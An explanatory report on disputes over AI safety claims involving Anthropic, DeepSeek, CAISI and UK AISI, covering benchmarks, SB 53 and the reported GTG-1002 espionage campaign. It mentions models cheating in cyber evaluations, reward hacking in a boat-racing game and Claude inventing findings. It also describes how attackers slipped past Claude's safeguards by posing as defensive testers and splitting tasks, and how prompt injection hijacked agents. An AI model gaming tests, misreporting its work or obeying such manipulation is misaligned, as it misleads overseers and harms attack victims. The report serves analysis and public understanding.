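# Public disputes over AI model safety claims in political and commercial conflicts

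## What companies and governments claim about model safety, and who can check

Public disputes over AI safety claims, mostly between governments and AI developers, concern what a model can do, how well its protections work, or how the people responsible for it behaved. A safety claim is any public statement about how dangerous or safe a model is, including developers' warnings as well as their reassurances. In 2025 and 2026, defence contracts, bans, market access and the wording of laws came to depend on such claims. The two sides rarely worked from the same evidence, which makes the disputes hard for outsiders to follow.

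In a small example from spring 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared its V4 Pro model with the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the model's lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, put it at about eight months.

Much of the difference seems to come from the choice of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score for V4 Pro, measuring it at 90%, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 from the US company Anthropic. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks on which it reported results. CAISI also chose its own, but it committed to the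 list before it had results. This answers the suspicion that it picked tests V4 Pro would fail, but doesn't show that the list is the right one. Both have an interest in the results, since DeepSeek has a model to promote and CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI.

### Three kinds of claim

DeepSeek and CAISI were both making capability claims, which are statements about what a model can do. A developer makes the same kind of claim when it announces that its model can find software flaws. Testing such a claim means giving the model tasks it cannot have seen before, publishing the conditions, and letting someone else repeat the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in a blog post that raising the cap on the computing power a test allows changes the measured capability, and even how fast frontier models appear to be improving. It also found models cheating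 in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It is easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the skill or have been given too little computing power or poor instructions.

A safeguard claim is a statement about how well a model's protections prevent misuse. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that no tester had yet found a general way to defeat the protections of its Fable 5 model. The only way to test such a claim is to attack the protections. One working attack refutes the claim, while failed attempts support it in proportion to the skill and time of the people who tried. The developer's records of real use are also evidence, but only of the misuse that its monitoring catches.

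A conduct claim is a statement about what a company or a government did, knew or could do. Anthropic made one in the same document when it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a problem with Fable 5. Settling that claim would take letters, e-mails, meeting notes, timestamped system logs or sworn testimony, because no benchmark can test what evidence the government provided.

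Companies and officials often combine capability claims and conduct claims in one statement. When a company says it is withholding a model because the model is too dangerous to release, it makes a capability claim about the danger and a conduct claim about its own motive. Proving that the model is dangerous would not prove that the company withheld it for that reason. Similarly, if an official says that a company's model is unsafe and that the company knew it, proving that the model is unsafe would not prove that the company knew.

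### How a claim comes about

Most safety claims start with the developer, whose staff run benchmarks and trials during a model's training and again before its release. They also red-team the model, which means deliberately trying to make it fail, and often bring in outsiders to help. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards.

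A developer reports its tests, the risks it sees and its safeguards in a document called a system card. The card is often the most detailed public account of a model, and the company's critics and defenders tend to quote the same one. But the company decides which tests to include and how to word the results, and outsiders can check the reasoning in the card far more easily than they can notice what it leaves out.

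Some developers also give government testers access to models before release. CAISI states that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. This helps because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. Results from these modified models support claims about capability, but they show almost nothing about what a member of the public could get the released product to do. In a dispute, people who are alarmed can quote these results as if anyone could obtain them, and people who are less worried can treat the product's refusals as if the model lacked the ability.

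The last stage is evaluation by third parties, who belong to neither the developer nor the government. They run their own tests or review a developer's risk assessment, and sometimes work across several firms. One example is the Frontier Risk Report, which the evaluator METR describes in *Why donate?*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside these firms escape the companies' control.

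### Jailbreaks and uplift

The terms "jailbreak" and "universal" come up in almost every argument about safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give answers its safeguards should block. It is universal if it works for a wide range of requests and narrow if it works for only a few.

News that someone has jailbroken a model is not very informative, because nearly every model can be jailbroken. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the first trends report from its AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government acknowledged that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance, and says it aims to ensure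 that jailbreaks are either narrow or take a lot of resources to find. In a dispute, the severity of the particular jailbreak is what matters, but Anthropic concedes that developers and governments have no agreed scale for measuring it.

The company has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Quartz (2026), the draft would score a jailbreak on four measures:

- capability gain, or how much more the attacker can do with it;
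- the breadth of that gain;
- ease of weaponization, or how much work lies between the model's answer and real harm;
- discoverability, or how easily someone else would find the same trick.

A shared scale would help, because one side can now call a finding "a jailbreak" and the other "a minor flaw" without either being wrong. But the firms drafting this one would have their own products graded on it.

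Uplift is the ability a model gives a user beyond what other available tools provide. It is hard to decide which tools to compare the model with. In an invented example, 10 in 100 amateurs can complete an attack with a search engine, 30 with a rival company's model, and 33 with a new model. The new model adds 23 successes per 100 compared with the search engine, and 3 compared with the rival's model. By this definition the uplift is 3 per 100, because the rival's model is an available tool.

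Anthropic argued that the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 added nothing because other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what it had unlocked. If that is correct, it is a good argument against singling out one product, but a weaker argument that there is no safety problem. If every developer compares its model with its rivals' latest, dangerous capabilities across the industry can grow substantially in small steps without any company reporting much uplift. An official responsible for security may reasonably care about the total increase.

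### Who can see what

The developer has the most information, including every version of the model, even those without safeguards, logs of customer use, and internal test results left out of the system card. A government may have classified intelligence that the developer lacks about who wants to misuse a model and how. CAISI's agreements with developers provide for testing in classified environments, and the public would not normally see the results. Everyone else relies on published summaries or tests the public product without access to its logs.

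Open-weight models are an exception because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on rented cloud machines without depending on DeepSeek for access, which made it easier to check in this respect than the closed American models.

Claims about what a company or government did are often hard to check because a key document is unpublished. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 but did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters (2026), whose reporters saw a copy, found that it cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the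 models. Both accounts may be accurate, since the order could state a general fear without giving technical details, but the public cannot check either account against the text. Rules for testing models can also go unpublished. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

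Three testing bodies can check the parties' claims. One is CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute and since autumn 2026 CAISSI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The US government gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It gets early access to models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and updated versions remain in effect, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. It is uncertain how much of this work the public will see. Administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing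 its assessments, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but a joint study with its British counterpart followed in July.

UK AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *About* page, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Its many publications include an estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, which it puts at four to seven months. That is closer to DeepSeek's figure than to CAISI's, but it covers only cyber skills.

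METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donors, including UK AISI, fund its work. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses free access, which they grant voluntarily, and large amounts of free computing credit. By contrast, Apollo Research, another testing organisation, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as their counterparts in established industries do.

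None of the three can compel a developer to hand over a closed model. The Associated Press points out that companies can limit the access of independent evaluation firms or do without them. Testers who hope to see the next model early thus have some reason to stay on good terms with its maker, though a company that wants the public to believe its claims also needs somebody else to confirm them. Access also comes with confidentiality requirements. METR explains in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that only the researchers on a given evaluation may see an unreleased model's output, and that the rest of the staff know the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Testers probably couldn't get access without such promises, but the outsiders who know most about a model are often not free to talk about it as a result.

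### How a dispute acquires force

Disagreements over test results spread beyond specialists because governments can act on them. Governments can do this in several ways, some of which make more evidence public than others.

Procurement is a government's most direct way to put pressure on a company, because the government is also a customer and can cancel a contract or decline to sign one. The US government can go further and designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which bars it from defence work as a security threat. The Commerce Department can also use export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It can impose them on a single firm by sending an "is-informed letter" stating that the firm now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of this power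 on AI models unprecedented. Such a letter can take effect before outsiders have seen the evidence behind it.

Product regulators, who enforce rules on online safety, privacy or consumer protection, can fine a company or order it to change its products, and they usually have to give reasons that a court can review. Investigations by regulators, prosecutors or legislative committees matter most for claims about conduct, because investigators with subpoena powers can demand internal documents that outsiders don't see. Legislation takes longer but affects more companies, since a claim about one model can persuade lawmakers to pass rules for every developer.

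Either side can make its case to the public without any legal power. Anthropic published its objections the day the export letter arrived, and much of what the public knows about the pressure on CAISI comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

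## Is Anthropic exaggerating the danger? From the 2025 White House accusation to Mythos

Since October 2025, critics have accused Anthropic of overstating the dangers of AI to gain an advantage over its competitors. The best-known version came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. The accusation combines a claim that Anthropic's warnings go beyond the facts with a claim about why the company issues them. Either claim could be true without the other, since a company can exaggerate a danger sincerely or describe it accurately because doing so is good for business.

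### Clark's essay and Sacks's charge

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and runs its policy work, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who is frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But people who turn on the light today, Clark wrote, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He added that he was "deeply afraid".

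Clark's talk also included evidence more concrete than the metaphor. He cited the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. It recorded a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning that the model sometimes behaved as if it knew it was an AI system. He also described a 2016 experiment from his time at OpenAI, where he worked with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. They had trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles through the same high-score barrel, setting its boat on fire each time, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Clark thinks language models have the same problem of pursuing the score instead of the purpose behind it.

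Clark said his argument didn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious, but his language still drew criticism. Elena Simperl of King's College London told The Stack, the technology site that published *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, that AI systems have no consciousness, emotions or intentions, and that talking as if they did leads to poor decisions.

Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. He also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and predicted that one would happen. Readers who already suspect Anthropic of using fear to get regulation will find support in that passage. Clark's stated purpose was to have transparency rules in place before the crisis came.

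Sacks replied on X, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a regulated firm shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

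The mention of the states referred to an earlier fight over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), the White House had backed the moratorium, arguing that 50 sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Anthropic called it "too blunt". After the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, Anthropic endorsed a California bill, SB 53. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused AI safety groups of using their influence in one state to bring in laws for the whole country.

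Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed the California bill only because Congress was slow. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, that tens of thousands of startups were its customers, and that harming them would make no sense.

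Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Sacks came from the venture capital industry, which funds startups, and had political grievances. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president and once likened Donald Trump to a "feudal warlord". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and said the company had chosen to present itself as the administration's foe. Hoffman, an investor who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that he said had invested in the company.

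Some observers who doubted Sacks's account still thought Anthropic benefited from fear. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on his long experience of corporate spin to judge that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that the staff were sincerely worried but called the company hypocritical for profiting from presenting safety as a problem while building the technology. If Albergotti is right, Clark and Amodei's sincerity counts against the charge of a deliberate strategy, but it doesn't show that their estimates of the danger are correct.

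### Whom the California law covers

Sacks's charge is easier to test once it is written out as an argument:

1. Anthropic's warnings overstate the risk.
2. The warnings lead lawmakers to write rules.
3. The rules cost smaller rivals more than they cost Anthropic.
4. Anthropic issues the warnings to get this result.

SB 53 is a good test of whether the rules fall on smaller rivals, because its public text defines which companies it covers. The version in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, sets two thresholds. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the most expensive training runs reach. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year. The main duties depend on which thresholds a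 company meets.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
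| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use of models | No | Yes |

Startups that build apps on other companies' models or train small models of their own have none of these duties. Such startups make up nearly all of the "startup ecosystem" that Sacks said the rules were damaging.

Amodei, however, overstated the point in the other direction. He wrote that the law exempts any company with revenue below $500 million and therefore applies only to the very largest. But a young company with little revenue and enough funding for a frontier-scale training run must still do everything in the first three rows of the table. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's guide, also notes that all frontier developers must publish transparency reports. The burden on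 such a company is light. Its report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A system card with this information is enough.

The endorsement itself is better evidence for Sacks. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Requiring everyone to do what one firm already does adds almost no burden for that firm, and more for its less prepared competitors. But Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar practices, and the bill's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 might therefore give Anthropic a small commercial advantage over a large rival that publishes less about safety, but Sacks's complaint was about startups.

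The thresholds could also change. California's legislators wrote into the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Anthropic called the computing threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. It also asked for more detailed disclosure and for regulators to have the power to revise the rules. A critic can reasonably reply that the exemptions of 2025 are weak evidence of what the rules will be in 2030. But that is a prediction about future laws, and Sacks had said that the damage was already happening.

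His claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation was weaker, at least in California. The legislature received the bill in January 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier attempt. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, three weeks before it became law. The company had some influence before that, since Amodei says it proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. It was also the only major AI lab to back the bill. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". Anthropic has since donated $20 million to a political committee that favours AI restrictions, according to *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026) by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy group.

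The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Sacks replied that any AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and approval while China adopted no such constraints.

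The capture charge is stronger against a regulator of that kind, because a small company may run out of money during months of waiting for approval, while a large one can keep paying its staff. SB 53 has no approval stage, and a developer only has to publish its documents by the time it releases the model. Some of Anthropic's proposals therefore favour large companies more than others. Kahn adds that regulation can favour big firms a little and still leave plenty of competition. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules.

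SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The wording doesn't limit the ban to reassuring statements, so a developer that knowingly invented a catastrophic danger to frighten lawmakers would apparently break this law, which Anthropic supported.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

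Clark's essay was mostly about the future, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, made a claim about something that had already happened. The company said that in mid-September it had caught a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. It called the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

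By Anthropic's account, the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless in isolation, and gave these to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take.

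Anthropic concluded that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and believed this to be the first documented large-scale cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention". Journalists and politicians widely repeated the percentage, but its meaning is unclear. Anthropic put the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort" without defining effort. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. Time is also a poor measure of whose contribution mattered most. An ordinary network scanner does nearly all the work of a scan, yet no one would call it an autonomous attacker. Anthropic's other main evidence was the speed of the activity, which reached several operations per second. That is too fast for a human to have typed each command, but it doesn't show how much judgment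 the model exercised between commands.

Security researchers mostly objected to what Anthropic left out. Reports of this kind usually contain indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Anthropic published none, didn't name the victims or the hacking tools, and gave no evidence for blaming China. A security specialist who writes as djnn complained that little in the document was verifiable, and a consultant, Kostas T, called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The researcher Daniel Card dismissed the affair as "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

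Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the story itself. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him as refusing to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Researchers who use these tools for honest work often run into refusals and errors, and he wanted to know why the attackers had not. Anthropic's document contains a partial answer. The attackers' false identity and divided tasks would explain the lack of refusals, and the attackers did run into errors. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

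That admission helps Anthropic's credibility. A company that wanted only to frighten people or advertise its model's power would have had good reason to leave it out. But Anthropic's record on similar claims was mixed. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of information security, wrote that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. Researcher Sean Heelan showed that the model had apparently invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and its fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

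Other companies had meanwhile published reports that support the claim that hacking groups linked to China use AI. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity reported that a group believed to have links to China was using language models. One clue was that the group made nonsensical decisions. Volexity also published the kind of technical indicators that Anthropic omitted. OpenAI described China-linked attackers who used its models to help write malicious software. But Anthropic's own logs remain the only evidence for the 80 to 90% figure.

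Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, quickly responded to the news by calling for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun thought Anthropic wanted rules that would shut out open models. He had an interest of his own, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on such models.

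The document doesn't fully support LeCun's accusation. In it, Anthropic asked for better safeguards and more sharing of threat information, and asked security teams to try using AI in defence, but it did not ask for a law or mention open models. Murphy drew the conclusion about regulation himself. Anthropic may have expected someone to do so, and it was lobbying for AI rules elsewhere, but the document alone doesn't show that it published to encourage regulation.

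China's Foreign Ministry did not accept the accusation. Anthropic had withheld its reasons for the attribution, so outsiders could not judge which side was right.

Anthropic did say that it had informed the authorities and industry partners, and had shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. There are good reasons not to publish more. Victims of espionage often don't want to be named, and attackers can learn from a detailed account how they were detected. But Volexity published indicators without naming every victim, and publishing a file fingerprint would not embarrass anyone. If the authorities or a victim confirmed the details, the public would have reason to believe Anthropic's stronger claims. Until then, it is reasonable to accept that attackers misused Claude in a serious campaign and to suspend judgment on how much of the work humans did. OpenAI's models hacked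 the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that AI agents can carry out real intrusions, but it doesn't prove anything about what happened in September 2025.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. According to an Associated Press story republished by Newsmax, the company's reason was that the model was "strikingly capable" and could surpass human cybersecurity experts in finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to selected customers instead. Through an initiative called Project Glasswing, companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase would use it to secure critical software before attackers had anything comparable.

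Some in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. A company can easily call its product too dangerous to sell, and the claim makes the product sound extraordinary. The companies that got early access were also the kind of customers any AI developer would want.

The suspicion had a precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Clark and Amodei both then worked, announced a text generator called GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is a fair reason to be sceptical of such announcements, but the claim that Mythos Preview can break into computer networks is easier to test. A tester can give the model a network to attack, whereas the danger of GPT-2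 depended on what people would choose to do with fluent text, which no laboratory test could settle.

LeCun, who had left Meta by then, called the alarm "BS from self-delusion". Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s* reports that he was responding to a post in which Aisle, an AI security company, said smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis of software flaws Anthropic had presented. If Aisle is right, Mythos Preview gave attackers less additional help than the announcement implied.

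How much Aisle's result proves depends on what the smaller models had to do. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, and easier again once someone has published where it is. A fair comparison would give each model the same untouched software without hints, count false alarms as well as discoveries, and include the step from finding a flaw to writing a working attack. Aisle, which sells AI security, also has a commercial interest in arguing that its customers don't need a model they can't buy. A longer version of the story in The Times of India adds that cybersecurity firms using Mythos disagreed with LeCun. Those firms knew the model at first hand, but they also had privileged access to it that they might have wanted to keep.

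Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argued that Mythos Preview was near trend, meaning about as capable as one would expect from the steady improvement of earlier models. On this view, the announcement made an ordinary step look like a leap. This is a good objection to calling the model a sudden breakthrough, but it is less effective against the claim that the model was dangerous. If models become steadily better at attacking computers, one will eventually be able to do serious damage, even if progress stays on trend. Clark himself did not describe Mythos as unique. He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese developers to publish open-weight equivalents a year to a year and a half after that.

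The best public evidence came from UK AISI's own tests. One simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, in which the model had to get from a first foothold to full control. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later did so in 6 of 10.

Finishing a long chain is hard because a single failure can end the attempt. In a simplified case where all 32 steps are equally difficult, success at one doesn't affect the next, and the model can't retry, its chance of completing the chain is p^32, where p is its chance of succeeding at each step. Finishing 3 attempts in 10 would require a p of about 96%, and finishing 6 in 10 would require about 98%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the rate of complete attacks. Ten attempts are too few to estimate either rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the model can complete the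 chain.

UK AISI interpreted this more cautiously than some of the press did. It called the model a "step up" over previous systems and concluded that it "can exploit systems with weak security posture". That leaves open how the model would do against a well-defended company whose staff are watching for intruders. A simulation also can't show how many real attackers would get hold of the model or what they would do with it. The institute has no AI model to sell, though it could have a motive to favour Anthropic to keep its early access. Its decision to publish the limits of the result counts against that suspicion.

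The test supports Anthropic's capability claim but doesn't show why the company restricted access. A company that was short of computing power, or wanted its product to look exclusive, might have done the same.

Sacks partly withdrew his accusation in this case. On the podcast he co-hosts, he said that whenever Anthropic scares people, one has to ask whether it is a tactic, part of the company's "Chicken Little routine". But he gave the company credit on cyber capabilities, saying "this is more on the real side". He reasoned that as models get better at writing code, they also get better at finding bugs and combining several of them into a working attack. Marcus had cited the same steady progress to argue that the announcement was overblown. The two disagreed mainly about whether an expected danger still deserves a warning, and less about the model itself.

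Sacks's concession carries more weight than praise from Anthropic's investors would, because it weakened an argument he had been making for six months. But he is not a security researcher and had no test results to add to UK AISI's.

In August he again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which is consistent with what he said in April. A company can have a motive to exaggerate and still be right about a particular danger. The text of SB 53 is evidence against the charge that Anthropic was using the law to burden startups, but it isn't evidence of whether the company's warnings are true. The strongest version of Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 may well be true, but the company withheld the evidence others would need to confirm it. Anthropic had at least as much to gain from being believed about Mythos Preview, and an outside tester found that the model could do much of what the company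 had warned about.

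## The US government's safety tests of DeepSeek and the copying accusations

The US government also makes safety claims about AI models, and some of the most prominent concern Chinese ones. In July 2025, during a contest with China over trade and technology, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September, CAISI released an evaluation of DeepSeek, whose R1 model had startled the technology industry in January. Five months after the evaluation, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of copying abilities from Claude. Outsiders can check much of CAISI's evaluation but very little of Anthropic's accusation.

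### What CAISI measured in 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

One group of tests measured how easily AI agents could be hijacked. An agent that handles someone's e-mail also reads messages from strangers. As NIST explains, an attacker can put instructions in such a message, hoping the agent will follow them instead of doing its user's task. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and passed on login details. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than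 agents using American frontier models.

CAISI tested the models for political bias by asking them 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives some of the rates behind ratios such as "12 times" and "four times", which don't show how often something happened. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, lists the scores on eight performance benchmarks.

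| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Hijacking tests in which the agent tried to pass on two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Responses matching misleading party narratives | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (V3.1) | 2 to 3% |
| Hacking puzzles solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Real software problems fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% (V3.1) | 63% (GPT-5), 67% (Opus 4) |
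| Knowledge questions answered correctly (MMLU-Pro) | 89% (V3.1) | 90% (GPT-5 and Opus 4) |

The security differences are large. The political difference is smaller than "four times" suggests, at least in English, where V3.1's rate was only 5%, about double the American models' rate.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, despite their lower list prices. Ticong attributes this to the retries and extra steps DeepSeek's model needed to finish a job. The comparison used only one American model, GPT-5 mini, which cost 35% less on average for the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). iHLS notes that CAISI matched the two models by performance, not size. Matching by performance makes sense for a buyer, but a result for one pair of products can change with the next release or price cut.

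### How far the results support the Commerce Secretary

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the evaluation made it clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that DeepSeek's weakness showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, saying that including a model did not imply its "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", according to MeriTalk, and that CAISI's measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

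Lutnick's first statement fits the results on hacking and programming, but not those on the knowledge questions, where the models were about a percentage point apart. V3.1, the best DeepSeek model tested, also beat Opus 4 on three of the eight performance benchmarks. It beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on all but the two hacking benchmarks. That result matters to a business that wants to run a model on its own machines, because it can't do so with GPT-5 or Opus 4, which leaves only gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models among those CAISI compared.

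His second statement goes well beyond the tests, since CAISI had examined one Chinese company's models, too little to support a conclusion about "foreign AI" in general. The best argument for his position is that these models are widely used. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and a developer who builds an e-mail assistant on a model that attackers can easily hijack passes the weakness on to every customer. An official may also reasonably worry about depending on companies that answer to a rival government, even if no benchmark measures that risk. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the label "adversary AI", which expresses that worry but not anything CAISI measured.

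### Objections to the method

Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes and distributes AI models with their restrictions removed, so he has a stake in how the public sees open models. Several of his objections still deserve an answer.

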